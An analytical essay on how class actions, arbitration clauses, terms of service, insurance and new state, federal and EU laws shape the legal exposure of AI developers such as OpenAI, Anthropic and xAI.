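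The complaint that class actions mainly pay lawyers depends on how the payments are counted. *Who Benefits from BIPA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, examined eight Illinois settlements with consumers. Lawyers received an average of $11.5 million per firm in each case, and individuals received $506. This comparison is misleading because it sets a whole firm's fee against one person's share. If one firm's $11.5 million fee were a quarter of the settlement fund, the remaining $34.5 million would pay about 68,000 people $506 each.

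The lawyers' share looks smaller when measured across all settlements. According to Newswise, Fitzpatrick puts it at about 15 percent of the total. The Bureau found that lawyers received 24 percent of the cash that companies paid out. But a few very large cases dominate such totals, as critics of the Bureau's study objected. Seven of its 419 settlements provided more than $100 million each, while 204 provided less than $100,000 each. A typical small settlement may well benefit its lawyers more than its class, even though lawyers receive a minority of the money overall.

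Critics also doubt that the companies had always done something wrong. Johnston and Zywicki (2015), in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Arbitration Study*, argue that some companies settle only because defending themselves would cost more. Such suits give companies no reason to be careful, since careful companies pay as much as careless ones. The Bureau acknowledged that it had not judged the merits of the settled claims. In Judicature's *The Conservative Case for Class Actions*, the defence lawyer John Beisner argues against Fitzpatrick that private enforcement "goes completely off the rails" in class actions. Fitzpatrick replies that government agencies are usually worse at finding and paying victims. The FTC's figures only partly support him. When the FTC has a list of customers, it posts them cheques, and 67 percent of people cash them. When it has to ask for claims, 5 to 20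 percent of people respond, which is at least as high as the rate in a typical class action.

It is also unclear whether class actions burden business as a whole. Jotwell describes an argument that the $33 billion companies paid in federal class settlements in 2006 and 2007 was less than 0.2 percent of the revenue of the 500 largest American companies. Even if the overall burden is small, a start-up could face a claim larger than its value.

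The Bureau also checked whether exposure to class actions hurt customers. It compared credit-card companies that had dropped their arbitration clauses, which left them open to class actions, with companies that had not. It found no significant rise in prices or cut in lending, according to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Fact Sheet*. The comparison group makes this better evidence than most claims on either side, though large card issuers can absorb legal costs more easily than a young AI company can.

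### How far the findings apply to AI models

Most of these studies concern choices that a company fully controls. A bank can stop reordering payments, a baker can stop fixing prices, and Google can switch off a feature in one state. The most similar choice in the AI cases is downloading pirated books, followed by SafeRent's choice to score people with housing vouchers. If class actions deter price-fixing, they can probably deter those choices too.

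A developer only partly controls what a model does. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses 10,000 people a year, and the developer has a 40 percent chance of having to pay $5,000 for each accusation. Its expected payment is $20 million. A $10 million filter would prevent 4,000 of the accusations and reduce the expected payment to $12 million. That saves only $8 million, so the developer will not install the filter, although it would if the filter prevented all the accusations.

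The legal standard can change the result. If the developer is liable only for negligence and a court would consider the filter reasonable care, installing it removes the whole $20 million risk. The developer then has good reason to install it, but the 6,000 people the chatbot still accuses receive nothing. Under this rule, deterrence depends on courts identifying specific precautions, which the Georgia court in Walters's suit against OpenAI did not do.

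The most visible recent changes in model behaviour also had causes other than class actions. xAI restricted Grok's image editing after a public outcry, two weeks before the first class action against the company. Character.AI limited teenagers' use of its chatbots about a year before its bankruptcy, after families had sued individually. Both companies faced publicity, regulators and possible lawsuits at once, and there is no similar company without those pressures to compare them with.

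## How developers respond to the threat of class actions

A developer that fears a class action can reduce the harm its product does or make itself harder to sue. Anthropic reduced harm when it began buying books instead of pirating them, and so did xAI when it limited Grok's image editing. A clause that forbids users to sue as a class makes the developer harder to sue without changing the product. Some responses do a little of both. For example, withdrawing a feature from one state protects that state's residents and removes their claims, but doesn't change the product for anyone else.

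### Arbitration clauses and Concepcion

An arbitration clause requires customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision courts rarely overturn. A class waiver, usually part of the same clause, requires each customer to bring their claim individually. Together they stop customers from pooling negative-value claims, which would cost more to pursue individually than they could recover.

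California courts once refused to enforce many of these waivers when a company had allegedly cheated large numbers of customers out of small sums. Vincent and Liza Concepcion relied on that rule when they sued AT&T for charging them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that California's rule was overridden by the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements like other contracts. Justice Scalia reasoned that class procedures would make arbitration slower and more formal, and would expose companies to enormous awards with almost no right of appeal.

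AT&T's clause was unusually generous. The company paid for the arbitration of any non-frivolous claim, and if the arbitrator awarded a customer more than AT&T's last offer, she received at least $7,500 and double her lawyer's fees. The trial court thought customers might do better this way than in a class action. But AT&T could avoid the $7,500 by offering $30.22 to the few people who complained, and keep everyone else's money. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, doubted that any lawyer would take such a case. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's figures support him. In the financial markets it studied, consumers began only about 25 arbitrations a year for claims of $1,000 or less.

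Two years later, in American Express v. Italian Colors, the Court enforced a class waiver against merchants who could each recover at most about $38,500 and needed an expert analysis that would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars. On that reasoning, a customer who lost $30 because of a flaw in an AI model would have to arbitrate alone even if proving the flaw cost $2 million.

### Mass arbitration

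Plaintiffs' lawyers responded by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. Companies usually agree to pay most of the arbitration fees, because a court may refuse to enforce a clause that makes arbitration too expensive for consumers. In 2020 Judge Alsup, who later certified the class of authors against Anthropic, ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers. DoorDash owed about $1,900 in fees for each case, or some $9.5 million in total, before an arbitrator had considered any of the claims. By then it had decided it would prefer a class settlement. Amazon faced about 75,000 demands, many over recordings made by its Alexa assistant, and dropped its arbitration clause in 2021.

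The fees put pressure on a company whether or not the claims have merit, and defendants say the same about class actions. Many companies have since rewritten their clauses to group similar arbitrations. Amazon brought back arbitration and a class waiver on 14 August 2026, this time with batching rules, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. Customers accept the new terms by continuing to shop.

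Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the arbitration company handles claims in batches of up to 50 if the same or similar lawyers file at least 25 similar claims within 90 days. Each batch has one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. With 5,000 claimants in 100 batches, the fees at DoorDash's rate would fall from $9.5 million to $190,000.

Batching restores some of the efficiency of a class action, but only for people who have hired a lawyer and filed a claim. Courts also limit how companies can use it. In Heckman v. Live Nation (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce rules that allowed decisions in a few test cases to control the claims of Ticketmaster customers who had no part in those cases. OpenAI's rules seem more likely to be enforced, because each claimant takes part in the batch that includes her claim.

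OpenAI has also planned for a court refusing to enforce its class action waiver. If a court strikes down part of the arbitration terms in a way that would allow a class proceeding, the whole dispute section becomes void and the case goes to court. Companies that have to face a class usually prefer court to arbitration because they can appeal a judge's mistakes.

### What six developers' terms require

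Not every developer uses arbitration. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain neither an arbitration clause nor a class waiver. xAI's *Terms of Service* send disputes to courts in two Texas counties and use arbitration only as a fallback. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms like these, dates xAI's latest version to 12 October 2026. Character.AI requires arbitration and gives users one year to bring a claim, according to an automated review by Terms.Law (2026). The Google and Meta terms described below are older versions, which the companies may have revised.

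| Company | Version | Arbitration clause | Class waiver | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out within 30 days | Yes | Arbitration, with small claims court as an alternative |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | No | No | Courts in San Francisco |
| Google, general terms | May 2024 | No | No | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
| Meta, Facebook terms | January 2025 | No | No | Federal court in northern California, or state court in San Mateo County |
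| xAI | October 2026 | Only if the choice of Texas courts fails | Yes | Courts in Tarrant or Wichita County, Texas |
| Character.AI | August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Arbitration |

A company may have good reasons to leave out a class-action waiver. It avoids the fees of a mass arbitration, and a class settlement, unlike thousands of separate arbitrations, releases it from the claims of everyone who does not opt out. But without a waiver, its subscribers can sue together. According to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026), a judge in November 2026 allowed key claims to proceed over Anthropic's promise of "5x or 20x more usage" for Claude Max subscribers, and dismissed others.

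OpenAI and Anthropic also limit how much a user can recover. The limit is $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months (OpenAI) or six months (Anthropic), whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, that comes to $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic. Both companies acknowledge in their terms that the law may not allow the limit in every case, and courts are often unwilling to enforce such a limit when someone has been physically injured.

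### The SuperGrok ruling

All these terms apply only if the user agreed to them. Devin Rose created a free Grok account in March 2025 and in July paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, the paid version. He alleges that xAI did not make clear that the subscription would renew, that he could not work out how to cancel it, and that xAI charged him for three more months. His $90 claim is a typical negative-value claim. He wants to represent every American whose subscription renewed automatically at least once.

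xAI asked the court to send him to arbitration under the terms in force when he signed up. On 22 October 2026 Judge Noël Wise, of the federal court in northern California, refused, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports. Under the law she applied, a website can bind someone who never read its terms if it gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user did something that clearly showed agreement. Grok's sign-up page offered four buttons, with the notice at the very bottom of the screen. Rose pressed the second button and, in Wise's view, had no reason to read on. He did not have to tick a box.

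Wise adopted the reasoning of Judge Freeman, who had examined the same page in August in Skaggs v. X.AI, a proposed class action over the privacy of users' questions to Grok. Freeman rejected xAI's description of the notice as "a prominent banner". The notice was grey on black, and only a slightly lighter shade and an underline marked the links. Freeman refused to move the case to Texas, and Wise refused to send hers to arbitration. The two decisions suggest that xAI's arbitration fallback will not help it much against users of that page, because someone who never agreed to the choice of Texas courts has not agreed to the fallback either.

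The rulings may protect past users much more than future ones. Eric Goldman writes in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* that the necessary changes would be "trivially easy to implement". A company can move the notice above the buttons or, better, require a second click. The National Law Review reports that in a privacy suit over the children's gaming platform Roblox, a California court found the sign-up notice conspicuous and sent the case to arbitration. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit observes in *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* that companies agonise over what to put in their terms but very few consider whether users have agreed to them.

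Arbitration clauses are harder to impose on people who already have accounts. OpenAI's clause covers disputes that arose before the terms existed, and the company promises 30 days' notice of changes that seriously disadvantage users. Goldman describes Trimble v. Entrata, an August 2026 case in which a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause even though tenants had ticked a box before paying their rent online. Entrata could change its terms at any time without notice, so its own promise to arbitrate was worthless under Maryland law.

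### People who never signed up

Terms of service normally bind only the people who accept them. They usually don't bind a woman whose picture a stranger alters, a man whom a chatbot calls a murderer, or an author whose book a developer pirates, because these people haven't agreed to them.

The waivers therefore block many of the claims that would be easiest to group. Subscribers who paid the same price after reading the same advertisement make a good class, but they are also the most likely to have accepted a waiver. People defamed by a chatbot are usually free to sue together, but their claims differ so much that a court would probably not certify a class.

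The protection for outsiders is incomplete, because a victim may have an account for an unrelated reason. Three of the four plaintiffs in the January class action over Grok's images use X, and the fourth is not alleged to be a user. xAI argued that each of the three had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about new terms, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up pages. One plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later revisions. Judge Pitts kept the case in California.

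Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer, had less success when she sued xAI in New York over sexual images of her. Fortune reports that the company countersued almost immediately for breach of X's terms. In June 2026 a judge enforced the terms' choice of Texas courts. St. Clair had conceded that she had seen the terms. *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a judge refused in July to delay the transfer. The terms of her own account determined where she could sue, even though her complaint was about what other people had asked Grok to do to her pictures.

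A deployer can also use its own arbitration clause and class waiver. An employer could put them in its online application form, for instance, and job seekers would have little choice but to accept. The company that supplied the scoring software might be able to rely on the same clause, depending on the clause's wording and on state law. Microsoft recently failed to send ChatGPT users' claims against it to arbitration, although the judge dismissed the proposed class's antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

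### Contracts and insurance that move the cost

OpenAI's terms require any business that uses the service to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims arising from that use, which means covering OpenAI's legal costs and losses. Anthropic's consumer terms place the same obligation on every user, although few individuals could pay to defend a class action.

Suppose a recruitment start-up builds a screening tool on a developer's model, the model is biased, and rejected applicants win $20 million from the developer. If the start-up had agreed to indemnify the developer, the developer could recover the money from it. But if the start-up has only $3 million, the developer still loses $17 million and has good reason to fix the model. If the customer is instead a large bank that can pay in full, the developer loses nothing directly, even though it may be the only company able to correct the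 fault. The bank can respond by demanding tests, a lower price or a different contract. The indemnity doesn't change the applicants' claims in either case, because they never signed it.

Developers often promise to defend customers against copyright claims over generated material, as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each did for business customers in 2023, with conditions. This is sensible because customers cannot inspect the training data. Developers have been less willing to accept responsibility for how customers use a model's answers. OpenAI's terms forbid users to rely on output about a person for decisions on credit, housing, employment and similar matters. The rule would prevent harm if OpenAI enforced it, but otherwise it mainly helps the company blame the customer.

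Insurers have also begun to limit their share of the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its business policies that applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. Insurers can usually absorb one customer's large loss. They are more worried that a fault in one widely used model could produce claims against thousands of policyholders at once, which is when a class action is most likely.

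An insurance exclusion for AI makes a deployer more careful if it has assets to lose, but otherwise mainly reduces what victims can collect. An insurer that covers AI can require testing first and charge more for risky uses, so the spread of exclusions may remove a useful check on deployers.

### Reasons to know less

Lawsuits can also discourage companies from collecting evidence about their own products, such as conversation logs. These logs could show who received a false accusation, but they are expensive to keep and search, and they may help the plaintiffs. In the copyright cases against OpenAI, a court made the company keep, for months, chats it would otherwise have deleted, and later ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy.

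Those burdens are documented, but the suggestion that developers delete logs to defeat class actions is only an argument, and deleting logs also protects users from hackers and nosy employees. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep relevant records. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponents, a judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company. But a company that adopts a short retention period long before anyone complains will usually face no penalty.

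Bias testing raises a similar problem. The Workday case shows that a company can keep its bias tests from plaintiffs by having lawyers direct the testing. It is harder to show that companies avoid testing altogether, but a simple calculation shows why they might.

Suppose a new hiring tool has a 20 percent chance of being biased. If it is, applicants have a 10 percent chance of proving it and winning $50 million, so releasing the tool untested has an expected cost of $1 million. A test costs $500,000, and correcting a biased tool costs $3 million, which adds an expected $600,000. Testing the tool and correcting any bias has an expected cost of $1.1 million, $100,000 more than releasing it untested. If skipping the test raised applicants' chance of winning to 20 percent, the expected cost of releasing the tool untested would be $2 million, and the company would test.

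A developer might also personalise its product so that no two users have the same claim. A chatbot that adapts its flattery to each person is harder to challenge in a class action than one that sends everybody the same message. No developer is known to have personalised a product for this reason, and most do it because users like it. Workday has relied on differences between its customers' settings, but this shows only that variation helps a defendant once a lawsuit has begun. Plaintiffs can answer that the decision to personalise was the same for everyone.

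It is well documented that developers pay for past conduct and keep the product. Anthropic destroyed its pirated files but kept its models, and Google's settlement over its voice assistant required no change in conduct. Regulators have sometimes gone further. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. A class can ask for the same in a settlement, but it has to give up something in return, usually money.

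### Reasons to test and correct

Other rules give companies a reason to look for faults. Ignorance is no defence to a disparate-impact claim, and an employer that has never studied its hiring tool will struggle to prove that the tool is related to the job. In a negligence case, records of testing may be the best evidence that a developer took reasonable care. Detailed logs can also reduce the size of a class. Workday argues that its tools never scored most of the people who joined the case, and logs are the most convincing way to prove such a claim.

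Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence largely removes a danger that developers sometimes fear, that fixing a product will look like an admission. Plaintiffs cannot use a later repair to prove negligence or a product defect, though they can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. xAI's restrictions on Grok should therefore not count as proof that the earlier version was defective. If xAI had left Grok unchanged after the first complaints, each new image would have weakened its position.

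A company can also refund people before a court orders it to. In a 2011 case about Aqua Dots, toy beads that released a dangerous drug when children swallowed them, the Seventh Circuit upheld a refusal to certify a class of buyers because the maker had already recalled the toy and offered refunds. The judges saw little point in a lawsuit over refunds that customers could already get for free, when much of the money would go to lawyers and notices. xAI could make a similar argument against Rose if it offered to refund his $90 and everyone else's unwanted renewals.

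## Laws that make group claims easier or harder

A judge deciding whether to certify a class looks at what each member would have to prove, which depends on how lawmakers wrote the liability rule. Two laws could forbid the same biased hiring software, yet only one might support a class action. Wilf-Townsend, who described AI's opposite effects on class actions, writes that lawmakers can make group claims easier by making the developer liable or by penalising the use of an unlawful tool regardless of what it did to each person. He also suggests letting plaintiffs prove harm to a group when nobody can tell which members suffered it.

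### Making the developer liable

The Workday case shows why job applicants would rather sue one developer than hundreds of employers. A law can help them by requiring the developer itself to design the tool carefully, so that the whole class can challenge one design.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. But only the state's attorney general could enforce the act, so it would not have supported a class action. The legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

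The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, may be more useful to private plaintiffs. It drops the duty of care but confirms that developers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws for decisions their tools "materially influence". Mobley spent 17 months persuading a judge that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, an argument that applicants in Colorado may not need to make. The act also voids contracts that make either a developer or its customer pay for the other's part in discrimination.

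However, Colorado divides fault between developer and deployer, and a developer is liable only if the customer used the tool as intended. One employer might review every applicant with a low score, while another rejects everyone below a cut-off. If a jury blamed the developer for 70 percent of the harm at the first employer and 20 percent at the second, the class would need a separate finding for each. Dividing fault is fair to developers, but it brings back some of the individual questions that suing the developer was supposed to avoid.

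Making the developer pay for all the harm would simplify class actions, but deployers would have less reason to be careful. Developers often cannot see how customers use their tools, and might stop selling to small businesses or releasing models that anyone can modify.

### Penalising the use of a tool

Massachusetts forbids employers to make job applicants take a lie-detector test. In Baker v. CVS, an applicant to the pharmacy chain had to record a video interview, and HireVue's software allegedly assessed it for honesty. If the software counts as a lie detector, CVS broke the law each time it tested an applicant, and applicants would not have to show that the software misjudged them. The minimum award is $500 per violation, so 20,000 applicants would be owed at least $10 million.

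The Illinois biometric law works in much the same way, because the violation is collecting the data without consent. Minnesota similarly lets a person sue over a fake intimate image without first proving that it damaged her reputation.

Claims under such laws may still fail to meet the federal standing requirement. In 2024 a judge let Baker's suit against CVS proceed because he alleged that the company had not given him a legally required notice of his rights. She treated the missing information as a concrete injury, but noted that this reasoning might not extend to applicants who never took a prohibited test.

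The main drawback, as with other fixed damages, is that the total may far exceed the harm. Suppose a slightly biased hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 of 100,000 applicants. If the law awarded $500 to every applicant the tool scored, the employer would owe $50 million and might go back to human recruiters who are more biased. Wilf-Townsend points out that many decision-making tools will have some bias, so lawmakers should consider how much is acceptable. Penalising every use therefore makes more sense for tools that lawmakers want to ban, such as lie detectors, than for tools they want developers to improve.

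### Proving harm to a group

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs through a tool that rejects 6,000 of them, and experts prove that a fair tool would have rejected 5,000. The bias caused 1,000 extra rejections, but nobody can say which ones, because two equally fair tools may disagree about the same person.

A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused her loss. Each rejected applicant has only a one-in-six chance of having lost a job because of the bias, so all 6,000 would lose if each sued alone. If a fair tool would have rejected only 2,000, the chance would be two in three, and all 6,000 might win in full, in which case the company would pay for 2,000 losses it did not cause.

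Wilf-Townsend suggests paying each person in proportion to that chance. The law professor David Rosenberg proposed the same solution in 1984 for people exposed to toxic substances. If each lost job was worth $3,000, the possible rules would produce these results:

| Rule | Each rejected applicant receives | The company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each applicant must prove that the bias caused her rejection | Nothing | Nothing |
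| The law presumes that the bias caused every rejection | $3,000 | $18 million |
| Each applicant receives a sixth of the loss | $500 | $3 million |

Only the proportional rule makes the company pay for the harm it caused, although the figure of 1,000 may be too low because it is a net difference. The biased tool might have rejected 1,500 people whom a fair tool would have accepted, and accepted 500 whom a fair tool would have rejected. The award also depends on the experts' idea of a fair tool. If the company persuaded the court that a fair tool would have rejected 5,500 people, its bill would fall by half.

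TransUnion makes standing an obstacle in federal court, because a fair tool would have rejected about 5,000 of the 6,000 applicants anyway. One reply, which Judge Lin accepted in the Workday case, is that the tool injured all of them by making them compete on unequal terms. But that injury may not justify a payment based on the value of a lost job. A better reply is that each applicant lost a chance at a job. Many states already let patients recover damages when a doctor's negligence reduced their chance of survival, and a legislature could treat the chance of a job similarly. State courts could hear such claims even if federal courts would not. Judges probably can't create this right through Rule 23 alone, because Congress does not allow procedural rules to expand legal rights.

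The rule also seems unfair to individuals. The 1,000 people who lost jobs recover a sixth of what they are owed, while 5,000 others receive $500 for a loss they never suffered. The usual defence is that the alternatives are worse, since either the 1,000 get nothing or the company pays six times the harm. Courts have sometimes accepted this reasoning in discrimination cases. In a 1999 case about police promotions in Miami, a federal appeals court held that officers should share the value of the promotions they might have won, instead of each being paid as if they had been promoted. Courts have been much more reluctant to award proportional damages for toxic exposure.

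A judge could make the shares fairer by using the tool's scores. Someone who narrowly missed the cut-off probably had a better chance than one in six, and someone at the bottom had almost none.

In another of Wilf-Townsend's examples, no class member has a valid claim alone. Removing one little-read novel from a model's training data might not reduce the developer's profits at all, but removing 100,000 such novels might make the model unsellable. An author who sued alone for the developer's profits from her novel would recover nothing, even though the novels together were essential to the model. Current law requires the named plaintiffs to have valid claims of their own, so this kind of recovery would need a new law or an unusually creative judge.

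### Private lawsuits or public officials

These rules help a class only if the law lets private people sue. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on applicants or workers, who can sue after complaining to a state agency. California's companion-chatbot law also allows private suits. Texas and Colorado leave enforcement of their AI laws to their attorneys general.

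Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and other important services. A deployer must tell people that it uses an automated tool and, within 30 days of refusing someone, explain the tool's role. The person refused can then ask for the tool's name and the kinds of data it used, correct factual errors, and request a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

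Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. He must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks it can be corrected, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. That requirement expires in 2030. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind the office and leaves the phrase undefined. The promise may also leave out people with small losses, because a careless error that costs each of them $30 may be neither egregious nor intentional.

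New York City's experience suggests that public enforcement can miss many violations. The city requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its enforcement agency checked 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors who examined the same companies in 2025 found at least 17 possible violations.

The best argument for leaving enforcement to officials is that new AI laws contain vague terms. A company may not know whether its software "materially influences" a decision. An attorney general can issue guidance or a warning before seeking penalties, but if private plaintiffs can sue for fixed damages, the first ruling on the phrase might come in a billion-dollar class action. A legislature could reduce that risk by allowing private suits only for actual losses, or only after the company has had time to correct the violation.

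Colorado's law may still help private plaintiffs because it preserves their right to sue under older laws. A rejected tenant who learns the name of the tool can look for other people it scored. Deployers must also keep records for three years. Those records might show whom a tool scored, which is a central dispute in the Workday case.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but by late November 2026 it had not passed a general override of state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main attempts so far have come from the executive branch. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July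 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

The president cannot repeal a state law by order, as EPIC says. The administration has to persuade a court that a federal statute or the Constitution overrides it. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's original act, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's challenge could still delay the new version. Six months after Trump's order, other states were still increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

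Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan have worked on a narrower override of state laws. Under their June draft, the override would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and protections for minors. On 19 November Trahan called for a version that would also let states keep stronger protections. That approach will have better prospects in the House once Democrats take control in January 2027.

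Senate negotiators were considering a broader bill in September. The draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would probably not affect most current class actions, because they rely on general laws about copyright, privacy, discrimination and consumer protection. A federal duty of care could have a much larger effect. If Congress let people sue over breaches, a nationwide class could rely on one standard instead of state laws that vary in strength. But many injured people would have no claim if Congress left enforcement to an agency and also overrode state negligence law.

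### Collective actions in Europe

European consumers usually depend on an organisation to bring a collective action for them. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020, each country designates "qualified entities", such as consumer associations. An entity can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without a request from any victim. It can also seek compensation, and each country decides whether its residents must opt in or are included unless they opt out. People who live elsewhere must opt in. The loser generally pays the winner's legal costs, which discourages weak claims but makes even a good claim risky for a small charity.

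Article 110 of the EU's AI Act adds the act to the laws that organisations such as consumer associations can enforce. A consumer association could therefore sue over a chatbot that manipulates people in a way the act prohibits. But the act does not give victims a right to compensation, so they have to find one in other law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove that AI caused an injury, but withdrew it in 2025.

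New product-liability rules will fill part of the gap for products sold after 9 December 2026. They cover software and let a court presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. They could help the family of someone injured by a chatbot, but they do not cover discrimination or damage to reputation.

The Netherlands has had an opt-out system since 2020, under a law called the WAMCA. The Privacy Collective, a foundation, is using it to sue the software companies Oracle and Salesforce on behalf of about 10 million Dutch internet users. It alleges that their systems tracked people online, built detailed profiles and offered access to them in automated advertising auctions without valid consent. A court rejected the case in 2021 because clicks on a support button did not show that the foundation represented anyone, but an appeals court revived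 it in 2024. The case concerns automated profiling rather than a chatbot, but the same procedure could be used against a developer whose model profiled millions of users.

Under European privacy law, victims must show that they suffered damage, which can include distress, and there is usually no fixed sum per violation. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court held that losing control of personal data can be damage in itself, and suggested about €100 for a person whose details strangers had scraped from Facebook. That is far less than the fixed sums in Illinois, but the size of an opt-out class can partly make up for the difference, since €100 each for 10 million people would be €1 billion.

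The legal scholar Liubomir Nikiforov argues that gaps between European laws can leave people unprotected when an algorithm groups them together. A model might label certain people "likely credit defaulters" or "teenagers with elevated depression risk". They may not know the group exists, and it may change from week to week. The AI Act recognises risks to "groups of persons" but gives such groups no right to sue. The Representative Actions Directive covers consumers but not workers or small businesses. The main EU privacy law, the GDPR, protects identifiable people, but a developer may have built the groups from anonymous data.

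Nikiforov accepts that privacy law applies again once a company uses a label to make a decision about an identifiable person, but he objects that a court then sees a series of individual injuries and overlooks the harm to the group. He wants countries to prefer opt-out systems and to let trade unions and civil-rights groups sue over AI on behalf of people who are not consumers.

Nikiforov's case is most convincing for workers, because a union could easily represent employees whom the same software had scored. It is weaker for groups that nobody can identify. A court can stop a company from targeting them but cannot compensate them without finding out who they are. He also reads the GDPR as requiring an organisation to get each person's authorisation before claiming compensation on their behalf. If he is right, opt-out claims like the Dutch one are vulnerable where they rely on the GDPR.

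### Regulators and compensation funds

Lawmakers could also rely less on lawsuits by victims. A regulator can order a company to change, and a compensation fund can pay people without a trial.

| | Class action | Public enforcement | Compensation fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually years | Often years, though a warning can work quickly | Months, once the fund exists |
| Coverage | Everyone in the class, but often only those who file claims are paid | Can protect the whole public, but may pay nobody | Everyone who meets the fund's conditions and applies |
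| Cost | Lawyers' fees come out of the recovery or from the defendant | Taxpayers pay for staff and investigations | Companies or taxpayers pay, with little spent on lawyers |
| Independence | Officials cannot block it, but lawyers may put their fees first | Depends on elected officials and their budgets | Depends on who pays and appoints the administrator |

From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that errors were more common in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In December 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The regulator's order protected every shopper without anyone having to prove who had been misidentified, but it came three years after the company had stopped using the technology and did not compensate the people its staff had followed or searched.

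Compensation funds can pay much faster than litigation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government's Victim Compensation Fund paid about $7 billion to 5,560 injured people and bereaved families in under three years. But Congress supplied the money, and the cause was obvious. A fund for AI injuries would have to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, which could take as long as a trial. A fund would work better for harm that an administrator can verify from a document, such as a fake sexual image traced to a particular model.

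Independence is harder to secure if the company responsible for the harm pays for the fund. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP financed a claims facility run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, who had also run the September 11 fund. A judge ordered him to stop describing himself as independent of BP, because people deciding whether to give up their right to sue might believe he was neutral.

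A levy on the whole AI industry would not depend on one company and could pay people harmed by a developer that had gone bankrupt. A charge of 10 cents a month for each of 100 million users would raise $120 million a year, or $600 each for 200,000 claimants before administrative costs. But if every developer paid the same rate, careful developers would subsidise the others. The fund would have to charge developers more when their products led to more valid claims, to give them a reason to prevent harm.
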